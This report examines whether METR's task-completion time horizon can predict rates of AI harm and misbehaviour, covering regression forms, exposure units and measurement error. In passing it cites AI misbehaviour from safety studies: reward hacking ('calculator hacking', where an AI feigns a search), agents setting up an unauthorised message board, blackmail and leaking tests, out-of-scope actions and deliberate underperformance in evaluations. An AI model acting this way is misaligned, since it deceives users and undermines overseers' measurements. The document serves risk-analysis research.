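# Task-completion time horizon as a predictor of AI hazard and propensity rates

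## What a time horizon is and why it might predict risk

An AI's task-completion time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in 2025, and it has since become a common way to describe how fast AI capabilities grow. If the rate at which AIs cause harm rises or falls with the horizon in some regular way, the measure could also help risk analysts estimate that rate for a new AI before it has caused any harm.

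Predicting risk from time horizon could help analysts who build quantitative risk models. These models need inputs such as the number of harmful events per 10,000 runs, where a run is one attempt by an AI at one task. Developers replace their AIs too quickly for analysts to get such numbers by counting events in use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour, from four different AIs deployed within eight months. Even samples of that size miss the rarest events. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1 million.

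If the rate of harm follows a capability that evaluators can easily measure, data from older AIs can inform the estimate for a new one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for a related quantity, harmful capability uplift, which it defines as people's performance on a harmful task with an AI's help divided by their performance without it. Trials with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse, so the paper suggests fitting a regression of uplift on the benchmark scores of AIs already studied, then estimating a new AI's uplift from its own scores. It would save human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a preset limit. The proposal this report examines would use the time horizon in place of benchmark scores and predict a rate of harm or misbehaviour instead of uplift.

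### Rates, exposure and covariates

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts events, such as kilometres driven for cars, or runs, tasks or hours of operation for AIs. A hazard rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure, such as crashes per million kilometres. Propensity is the probability that an AI misbehaves when it has the opportunity, much like the chance that a driver who meets a red light on an empty street runs it. A covariate is the explanatory variable in a regression. For example, an insurer has no crash record for an eighteen-year-old who passed the driving test last week, so it sets the premium by age, because age predicted crashes among its earlier customers. For AIs, the covariate would be the time horizon instead of age. Analysts would normally use its logarithm, since horizons range from seconds to many hours.

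A trend in total harm can mislead without a measure of exposure, because harm can rise while harm per unit of use falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis by the AI insurance firm AIUC, combines several public series into an index of AI incidents and another of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose to almost 4 times its starting value and the usage index to about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80%. The size of the fall depends on which series are included, but the ratio fell no matter which single series was removed. The usage series include counts of ChatGPT and Gemini users, which are a crude measure of exposure because one user may ask a single question a week while another runs several agents (AIs that act through software tools over many steps) all day.

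Researchers who apply disease-surveillance methods to AI incidents face the same difficulty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incident counts by "exposure proxies" to turn them into rates. It also includes Google search trends as a covariate, to distinguish a rise in the underlying risk from a rise in reports caused by a burst of public attention.

### What METR measures

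METR uses a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. Each task's human time is the average over their successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. AIs then attempt the same tasks. For each AI, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses a success threshold, usually 50% and sometimes 80%.

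*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original suite of tasks. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes 8 hours. GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes.

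An AI's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is one point on that curve, so an AI can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on around a third, fails every time on around a third, and has mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular AI.

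A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are that an AI can complete. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Labour is serial if it can't be shared out among people working at the same time, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many people take the horizon to be the length of time an AI can work alone, but METR says this is wrong. AIs are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up.

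Mistaking human task time for the AI's running time would distort the hazard rate in a risk model. A hazard rate per agent-hour is based on the hours the AI runs. If an AI takes one hour to finish a task that takes a human four hours, an analyst who entered four hours of exposure would understate the hazard rate fourfold.

Risk was part of METR's motive for building the measure, but METR did not design it to predict harm rates. Kwa and colleagues complain that individual benchmarks saturate (the best AIs reach the top score, so the test no longer tells them apart), that test designers often pick tasks because current AIs fail them, and that no common scale could measure both GPT-2 and the AIs of 2025. They also note that many developers have committed to basing decisions about safeguards on measured capabilities. METR also uses capability evaluations in its own assessments of catastrophic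 risk, along with real-world impacts, extrapolation and information from the companies, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

### The appeal of the horizon as a covariate

Time horizons are expressed in minutes or hours, which people outside the field understand. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) identifies the key idea of METR's work as tying capability to a scale that exists independently of any AI. The main alternative it names is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The ECI can absorb far more test results because it needs no human timings, but its scores have no meaning outside the index. Prediction doesn't require such a meaning, and the ECI might well predict risk as well or better. But a familiar unit helps people judge whether a fitted relation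 is plausible. For example, they can consider whether an AI with a two-hour horizon should be able to carry out a data theft that would take a skilled intruder a week, whereas the same question about an AI with a given ECI score has no obvious answer.

Time horizon also varies widely across AIs, growing by a factor of more than 3,000 between GPT-2 and o3. This variation makes it more useful as a covariate in a regression than a benchmark on which older AIs all score near zero and newer ones near 100%.

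Evaluators can also measure a model's time horizon before release. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before its launch in November 2025. Measuring a horizon involves six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all, and METR says this typically takes at least one to two weeks. That is longer than an ordinary benchmark takes, but shorter than a human trial or a year of collecting incident reports.

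The link may also be causal. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than completing single steps. Many of the harms that most worry risk analysts, such as sabotaging a research project or attacking a company's network, require long sequences of actions. An AI that can't finish legitimate projects because they are too long may fail at harmful ones for the same reason.

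### Can the AI do it, and does it?

That argument concerns harmful capability, which is whether an AI could carry out a harmful act if it tried or if a user asked it to. It doesn't establish propensity, which is what an AI does when nobody has asked for harm. The time horizon measures ability on benign tasks, so inferring ability on harmful tasks from it is fairly direct, but inferring propensity is much less so.

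*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes a similar separation, treating "means" as one of three risk factors for misbehaviour by AIs that a developer runs in-house. If a developer can show that an AI lacks the skill for some route to harm, it can offer that as evidence of safety, provided that the AI did not deliberately underperform in the tests and that extra tools or further training will not supply the missing skill. An AI without the means has a rate of zero for that harm, but an AI with the means may have any rate, including zero. A short horizon might therefore limit the rate of misbehaviour that demands long and skilled work, while a long horizon would only remove that limit.

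Some misbehaviour needs next to no skill. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which an AI uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. They class it as reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by a route that the task setter did not intend. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations from a simulation and found 35.2 in actual use. It is hard to see what a longer horizon would contribute to such an act, and a regression on the horizon would have had little chance of anticipating it. (The 35.2 is a rate per conversation. To turn it into a propensity, one would have to count only the conversations in which the AI had occasion to do this.)

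Greater capability should make accidents rarer. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports on damage done by AI agents over repeated runs of the same tasks, and the more capable AIs did damage on fewer of the tasks. The paper cautions that the AIs also differed in model family, training data and alignment method, so this correlation does not establish that capability reduces danger. The same caution applies to nearly every comparison of this kind. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* separates misbehaviour from bugs and capability failures for other reasons, but a regression needs the same separation. If accidents become rarer as time horizons grow while skilled misuse rises, an analyst who pools them as "harmful events" may find a flat line and conclude that capability has no bearing on risk.

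Vaccaro and colleagues cite research which found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability. A test meant to measure good behaviour may therefore partly measure competence. If so, the time horizon could predict scores on that test very well without predicting propensity.

### Four tests for a covariate

Whether the horizon deserves a place in a risk model depends on four conditions.

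1. Evaluators can measure it consistently across AIs. Kwa and colleagues stress that a horizon is always relative to a kind of task and to the skill and background knowledge of the people who set the times. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so an analyst cannot mix figures from different task suites in one regression. Precision is a worry at the top of the range. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite it was using, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). That November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities which matter for AI research were also becoming more difficult to measure.

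2. It predicts the risk rate. A horizon can be an excellent measure of capability and still fail here, if the rate in question depends mainly on how developers train their AIs or on what people use them for. The answer may differ from one kind of harm to the next.

3. The relation holds for AIs that played no part in the fit. A line through a handful of past AIs will usually look respectable on those same AIs. Williams and colleagues ran a stricter check on a different covariate. They related earlier GPT-5-series AIs' results on deliberately difficult prompts to the rates of disallowed content seen in use, and predicted GPT-5.4's rates from that relation. Simulated conversations gave the better estimate in six of nine categories.

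4. It adds something beyond release date. Newer AIs tend to have longer horizons, and safety training, typical uses and the reporting of incidents have all changed over the same years. A regression on the horizon alone would give it the credit or the blame for every one of those changes. The fall in incidents per unit of use from 2023 to 2025, for example, would look like an effect of longer horizons whatever the true cause. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in the calculation of a horizon, so the two are separate measurements, but it takes AIs of similar date and different horizon to tell their effects apart. An even simpler rival is the forecast that a new AI will misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Williams and colleagues could not show that their simulation beat that forecast overall for GPT-5.4, although it did better in most of the categories where the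 rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

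## The arithmetic of predicting a risk rate from a time horizon

The equation for predicting a risk rate from a time horizon depends on whether the rate is the number of events per amount of use or the share of opportunities to misbehave in which the AI does so.

### Two regressions

For a hazard rate, the usual equation is

log(rate) = a + b·log2(horizon)

The logarithm on the left is the natural logarithm. With the horizon in hours, log2(horizon) is the number of doublings from one hour to that horizon, so it is 1 for a 2-hour horizon, 3 for 8 hours and 5 for 32 hours. The intercept a is the logarithm of the rate for an AI with a one-hour horizon. The slope b is the change in the logarithm of the rate for each doubling of the horizon, so every doubling multiplies the rate by e^b. If b is zero, the rate does not change with the horizon, and if b is negative, the rate falls as the horizon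 grows.

The same relation is easier to read as a power law, in which the rate is proportional to the horizon raised to the power k, with k = b/0.693. If k is 1, the rate doubles whenever the horizon doubles, and if k is 0.5, the rate doubles whenever the horizon quadruples.

Analysts observe counts of events, usually from different amounts of exposure. To allow for this, the analyst writes the rate as events divided by exposure and moves the exposure to the right-hand side, following the derivation in the University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Rate Models*:

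log(expected events) = a + b·log2(horizon) + log(exposure)

Statisticians call the last term an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, which assumes that doubling use doubles the expected number of events. Analysts usually fit this equation by Poisson regression, which treats events as independent and gives more weight to AIs with more expected events. Poisson regression can also include AIs with no recorded events, even though their observed rate is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

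For a propensity, the equation is

log-odds(propensity) = a + b·log2(horizon)

The odds are the chance that the AI misbehaves divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a propensity of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by e^b. Using odds keeps the predicted propensity below 100%. If an AI with a 2-hour horizon misbehaves at 20% of its opportunities and one with an 8-hour horizon does so at 40%, the rate equation predicts 80% at 32 hours and an impossible 160% at 128 hours, while the log-odds equation predicts 64% and 83%. When events are rare, the two equations give nearly the same predictions because odds and probabilities are almost equal. *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) treats the rate equation as the limiting case of the log-odds equation for this reason.

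METR's success curve is also a log-odds regression, as Nguyen and Fithian explain. The horizon estimated from that fit then becomes the covariate in a regression that predicts risk.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI with a 2-hour horizon has 10 harmful events in 10,000 runs, and an AI with an 8-hour horizon has 20 in 10,000. The horizon has quadrupled and the rate has doubled, so k = log(2)/log(4) = 0.5. A 32-hour horizon is four times longer again, so the predicted rate doubles to 40 events in 10,000 runs.

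The figure of 40 is uncertain because it rests on counts of only 10 and 20. If events are independent, the logarithm of a count has a standard error of roughly one over the square root of the count. The logarithm of the ratio of the two counts is log(2), or 0.693, and its standard error is √(1/10 + 1/20), or 0.387. The 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from -0.07 to 1.45. Dividing by log(4), or 1.386, gives a range for k from about -0.05 to 1.05. The counts are therefore about as consistent with a rate that doesn't depend on the horizon as with one that rises in proportion to it.

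The prediction is 20 × (20/10), or 40 events in 10,000 runs. Its logarithm is 2·log(20) − log(10), with a standard error of √(4/20 + 1/10), or 0.548, which gives a 95% range of about 14 to 117 events. The count of 20 enters twice because it sets both the starting level and the steepness of the line. Treating the starting level of 20 as exact and varying only k would give a range of 19 to 85, which is too narrow.

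These ranges are Wald intervals, a simple approximation. Gillibert and colleagues calculated how often intervals for the ratio of two rates miss the true value, and found the Wald interval badly biased when the two counts are very unequal, even with 20 or more events in each group. They recommend the likelihood-ratio interval, which stayed reasonably accurate as long as both groups had an expected count above one. For 10 and 20 events, it gives a range for k of -0.03 to 1.08, close to the Wald range. Severe harms will often produce very small counts, and no method gives a narrow range for those. For one event against ten, the likelihood-ratio interval for the ratio extends up to about 183.

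With 100,000 runs of each AI and the same rates, the range for k would shrink to 0.33 to 0.67 and the prediction to between 28 and 56 per 10,000. But more runs reduce only the random error in the counts. AIs with the same horizon may also have different underlying rates, and a line through two points fits both perfectly, so the analyst can't see how far AIs usually deviate from it. If they typically deviate by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale), the range for the AI with the 32-hour horizon becomes about 4 to 370 per 10,000 with the original counts. Even unlimited runs of the same two AIs would narrow it only to about 6 to 280, so the analyst needs more AIs to narrow it further.

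### Which changes of scale matter

The choice of task suite affects the measured horizons, and it could also change the risk estimate, depending on how the horizons change. The table shows the invented example recalculated for three other suites, with the event counts kept at 10 and 20.

| Task suite | Horizons of the two AIs in the fit | Horizon of the new AI | k | Prediction per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
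| Original | 2 and 8 hours | 32 hours | 0.5 | 40 |
| Halves every horizon | 1 and 4 hours | 16 hours | 0.5 | 40 |
| Stretches the log scale evenly, by a factor of two | 4 and 64 hours | 1,024 hours | 0.25 | 40 |
| Moves one AI only | 2 and 4 hours | 32 hours | 1 | 160 |

Multiplying every horizon by a constant adds the same amount to every log2(horizon), which changes the intercept but not the slope. In lecture slides on regression, Breheny fits a yearly count of cases to the calendar year and gets an intercept of -397 and a slope of 0.20. When he counts years from 1981 instead, the intercept becomes 3.34 and the slope is still 0.20.

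This only works if every horizon comes from the same suite. If the analyst fitted the line to the original horizons and then entered the new AI's halved horizon of 16 hours, the prediction would be 28 instead of 40.

Stretching the log scale evenly changes the slope, k, but not the predictions, because the new AI's position is stretched along with the others'. A value of k therefore has no meaning without knowing the task suite used to measure the horizons. If one study reports a k of 0.5 and another reports 0.25, they may have found the same relation.

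The scale of an AI's ability can be chosen just as freely. Nguyen and Fithian estimated Rasch abilities, which are scores for how well an AI does on the tasks, without converting them into human time. After they shifted and stretched these scores to best fit METR's log horizons, the two matched with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). For those AIs, a risk regression on Rasch ability would give nearly the same predictions as one on METR's horizons. Converting ability into human time therefore seems to add almost no predictive power.

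Predictions change when a new suite, or a new way of estimating horizons, changes some AIs' horizons by a larger factor than others'. In the last row of the table, changing one AI's horizon from 8 hours to 4 quadruples the prediction. Real reanalyses do change horizons unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs, so an AI needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A regression on log2(horizon) counts these increases as equal because both are tenfold. Random error in the measured horizons also affects AIs by different amounts, and on average it flattens the fitted slope.

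### Runs or hours

People tend to give an AI longer tasks once it can manage them, so events per run can rise while events per hour stay flat or fall. Suppose that the invented AI with the 2-hour horizon ran for half an hour at a time on average, and the one with the 8-hour horizon ran for two hours. Each AI's 10,000 runs then add up to 5,000 agent-hours for the weaker AI and 20,000 for the stronger one. With 10 and 20 events respectively, their rates are 2 and 1 per 1,000 agent-hours. k is therefore 0.5 when the rate is measured per run and -0.5 when it is measured per agent-hour.

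For the AI with the 32-hour horizon, both versions predict 40 events in 10,000 runs if its runs last eight hours on average. If users keep its runs to two hours, the per-run version still predicts 40 but the per-hour version predicts 10. The per-hour version is better if the AI is at risk of doing damage for as long as it works, and the per-run version is better if the danger arises once per task, for example when the AI misreads its instructions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, with self-driving cars as its main example, that exposure is part of what an evaluation sets out to measure and not a correction to make afterwards.

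Run lengths can change without any change in the AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across releases of new AIs, which suggests that users' growing trust and changes to the product played a part. The kind of work may also change. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use agents for different work. An offset for hours would correct for longer runs but not for a shift to riskier tasks.

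A further difficulty is that few evaluations report exposure in a usable form. For Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, the basic unit is the attempt, and an attempt can end the run in several ways: the AI finishes the task, stops safely or does something outside its permitted scope. If these chances stay constant, the share of runs that end in an out-of-scope act is

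(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

where e is the chance of an out-of-scope act at each attempt, h is the chance that the run ends at that attempt for any reason, and K is the maximum number of attempts. Imagine two AIs that each have a 0.1% chance of an out-of-scope act per attempt and a limit of 50 attempts. One has a 10% chance of finishing the task at each attempt and the other a 2% chance. The formula gives an out-of-scope act in about 1.0% of the faster AI's runs and 3.1% of the slower one's. The faster AI is no better behaved, but it spends less time exposed. A regression on events per run would credit its capability with a threefold gain in safety.

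Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found 17 different units of exposure, ranging from a tool call to a minute of elapsed time. The exposure was unusable in 53 of the evaluations because they counted only whole runs or tasks, or set no limit in the unit they used. An analyst can't put hazards per tool call, per turn and per minute into one regression without converting them to a common unit, and the published results rarely allow that conversion.

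How difficult the task is for the AI also matters. OpenAI has described an evaluation in which its agents set up an unauthorised message board. Bouke calculated from the company's figures that tasks no AI had ever solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as other tasks. If that pattern is general, two AIs with different horizons could show different rates on the same tasks simply because one got stuck more often.

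### From mistakes to harm

For accidents, a simple argument suggests what k should be. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a task as many independent steps, where one wrong step spoils the whole task. If the AI gets each step wrong with probability ε, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step and 138 steps at 0.5%. The horizon is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate.

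Suppose also that a fixed share of errors do harm. Harm per step would then halve each time the horizon doubled, which means k = -1. If users lengthened tasks in proportion to the horizon, harm per run would not change, and k would be 0. An analyst who found k near 0 for harm per run might conclude that the horizon was useless as a covariate, even though the same data would show harm per step falling steeply.

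This is a useful benchmark, but it rests on strong assumptions. A fixed harmful share is plausible for carelessness, such as deleting the wrong file, but much less plausible for deliberate misuse or for an AI that works around a restriction. The model also assumes a constant failure rate within a task, so each additional minute of task length carries the same chance that the AI fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve cannot confirm this assumption.

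But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. As length increases, the AI fails nearly all of the hard tasks, and its remaining successes come mostly from the easy ones. The overall curve then flattens, as it would if the AI became more reliable the longer it worked. The same curve can appear even when the failure rate within each task rises as the AI works.

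Running each task several times provides some of the missing information. In repeated runs on METR's original suite, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five frontier AIs. The result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and on TH1.1 it varies with how METR obtained the human times. These rates also measure only task failure. An AI can fail a task without hurting anyone, or do serious damage while earning a passing score, so an analyst can't read a hazard rate off a horizon curve.

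### Release date and developer

If horizons grow steadily over time, a regression can't easily separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of a later release. Suppose the invented AI with the 2-hour horizon came out in January 2025 and the one with the 8-hour horizon in January 2026. A rate that doubles when the horizon quadruples then fits the data as well as a rate that doubles every year. Both patterns predict 40 events in 10,000 runs for an AI with a 32-hour horizon released in January 2027.

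The two explanations make different predictions for an AI that is off the trend. For example, a small, cheap AI released in January 2027 might have a horizon of only 2 hours, in which case the horizon equation predicts 10 events and the date equation predicts 40. Small new AIs, and old ones that people still use, are therefore much more useful for testing the two explanations than another frontier release.

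An analyst can put both log2(horizon) and release date in the same regression, but the estimates become less precise the more closely the two are correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of b is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.98 it is about 5 times. Other variables, such as training compute, move with them too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites an analysis in which the horizon follows a power law in training compute, which has also been growing exponentially.

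This may not matter much for forecasting the next frontier AI. As long as the horizon and the other factors that affect risk keep rising together, the growth rate of the risk is k times the growth rate of the horizon. The forecast fails when they stop rising together, for example if developers change their safety training while horizons keep growing.

AIs from the same developer often share training data and safety methods, and sometimes a base AI, so if one misbehaves more than its horizon would suggest, the others probably do too. If a sample has four AIs from each of three developers, and the deviations of AIs from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the 12 AIs provide about as much information about an average rate as five independent AIs would. The estimate of the slope can be affected more than the estimate of the average. If the developer with the longest horizons also trains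 its AIs most carefully, the regression will attribute the effect of that care to the horizon.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this with real data in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which compared AIs' scores on several agent-safety benchmarks. With seven AIs, they found an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, a correlation of -0.64. With 18 AIs, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven AIs at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the full-set result ranged from -0.22 to +0.39 depending on which single developer they left out.

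They also found that AIs from different developers differed in safety even when they had similar scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. After they adjusted for those scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on a test of blackmail and leaking, and for over half on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass an AI's safety training). Within developers, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and was close to zero on average.

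One remedy is to give each developer its own intercept, so that the slope comes only from comparisons between AIs from the same developer. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but it makes the problem with dates worse, because a company's newer flagship AIs nearly always have longer horizons than its older ones.

### Testing the line on an AI it has not seen

A risk analyst needs to know whether the relation holds for a new AI. The most direct check is to fit the line without one AI, predict that AI's rate and compare the prediction with the count. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. That is a good test of whether a success curve holds for new tasks, but it does not test whether the curve holds for a new AI, because every AI appeared in every fit.

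The held-out AI should also resemble the one the analyst wants to predict. For the next frontier AI, the analyst should hold out an AI with a longer horizon and a later release date than any in the fit. Leaving out AIs at random mostly tests whether the line can predict rates for AIs that fall between those in the fit, which is easier. To test predictions for a new developer, the analyst should leave out all of one developer's AIs at once.

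A single held-out AI is still a weak test of the horizon equation. Suppose someone runs the hypothetical AI with the 32-hour horizon 10,000 times. After also allowing for chance in the new count, anything from about 13 to 122 events would be compatible with the prediction of 40. A count of 20 would fit both the horizon equation and the forecast that nothing changes from one AI to the next. A count of 40 would be more informative, because chance alone would be unlikely to produce a count so far above the predecessor's 20.

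Wang and colleagues ran something close to a held-out test, but with the knowledge and reasoning scores instead of a time horizon. Among their first 21 AIs, the more capable ones tended to do worse on the test of blackmail and leaking, with a correlation of -0.45 between capability and safety. Among the 19 AIs they added later, the correlation was +0.07. The samples are small enough that the true relation could be the same in both groups, but a regression fitted to the first group would have predicted a decline in safety with capability that did not appear in the second.

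## How METR measures the horizon and what reanalysis of its data shows

METR estimates each AI's horizon from a few hundred tasks and an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer. Other reasonable assumptions give different horizons. A risk regression treats the horizon as a known number, and some of these differences would change the predicted risk.

### From runs to a horizon

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. By METR's count, 157 of the tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are single-step tasks that take a person seconds, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

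METR runs the AI in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. The AI usually attempts each task six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. When a task gives a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human performance. On an HCAST task, that is the target score the human testers had to reach. On a RE-Bench task, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for passes the AI earned by reward hacking, and correct those scores.

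METR then fits this curve to the AI's results:

log-odds(success) = β × (log2(horizon) − log2(human time))

The fit finds the horizon and the β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When a task's human time equals the horizon, the right-hand side is zero, which means even odds. For any other success threshold p, the horizon is

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ((1 − p)/p)^(0.693/β)

β is the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, so the odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 per doubling. If most AIs have a β below 0.25 on some set of tasks, METR considers human time too weakly related to success for a horizon to mean much.

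An AI tends to pass or fail similar tasks together, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

For GPT-5 on TH1, the original suite, this procedure gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's report on GPT-5 also gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted when it came out. Together the two figures imply a β of about 0.56, and the fitted curve then gives these chances of success:

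| Human time of the task | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The curve of success rate against task length falls slowly, so GPT-5 should still complete about one in nine tasks that take a person 30 hours, 13 times its horizon. A short horizon therefore makes a long harmful project unlikely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. The bottom of the curve is partly guesswork, because METR has few 30-hour tasks and none longer.

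To get a margin of error, METR randomly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the runs 10,000 times, with replacement, and refits the curve each time. METR (2026) reports in its release notes for TH1.1 that the 95% range for GPT-5's time horizon on TH1 is 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes, or about a factor of two in either direction.

### Shared errors and uneven ones

Much of this factor-of-two error is common to all the AIs, and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect a risk prediction that uses the horizon as a covariate. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AIs, so a suite that happens to include easy ones raises every AI's horizon. METR accordingly describes the error bars as a bit smaller for comparisons between AIs.

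Errors in the human times also seem to affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which depends on the ratios between horizons, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The rest of the error differs from one AI to the next, and it flattens the fitted slope more when the sample covers a narrower range of horizons. A pessimistic assumption is that each horizon has an independent error of a factor of two either way. The slope then shrinks by about 5% if the AIs' horizons are spread evenly on the log scale from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, but by about 44% if they run only from 3 to 12 hours. Using only recent AIs therefore makes the slope much less reliable, though an analyst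 might prefer them because their safety training is most like that of the next AI.

Changes to the suite cause more trouble because they affect AIs unevenly. To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the 170 in TH1, removed 15 and revised 53. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.5's from 4.8 to 5.3 hours. If some harm were ten times as frequent with GPT-5 as with that version of GPT-4, a line through those two AIs would predict a rate for Opus 4.5 84% above GPT-5's with the TH1 horizons, but only 25% above it with the TH1.1 horizons.

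METR switched to new evaluation software at the same time. The switch explains a fairly small share of the changes, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software on the same tasks. A horizon therefore describes an AI together with its scaffold, and users who build a better scaffold may get a more capable agent than the published horizon suggests.

### METR's own check of its assumptions

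Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made every AI's curve too shallow. Alexander Barry described the problem that month in a research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A strong AI passes most of the suite, so most of its results are for tasks below its horizon. A curve that is too shallow then falls to 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. For weak AIs, the mistake understated the horizon. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

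Failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve in the same way, even without the penalty. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it fit poorly. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

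Carelessness on easy tasks can lengthen an AI's measured horizon, and it may well also lead the AI to do more accidental damage. A regression could then show accidents rising with the horizon when carelessness causes both.

Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Some gave all AIs the same slope, capped the chance of success at 99.5% or used a curve that allowed for more failures on easy tasks. Others averaged success over tasks of similar length instead of using a formula. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of method because it was closest to the top of the suite, and its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods. For recent AIs, most alternatives gave shorter horizons than the standard fit, by up to 35%.

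To see which fit predicts best, Barry left out one task family at a time for each AI and used each fit to predict the AI's results on that family. The fit with a single slope for all AIs had the lowest error. Estimating a separate slope for each AI, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information.

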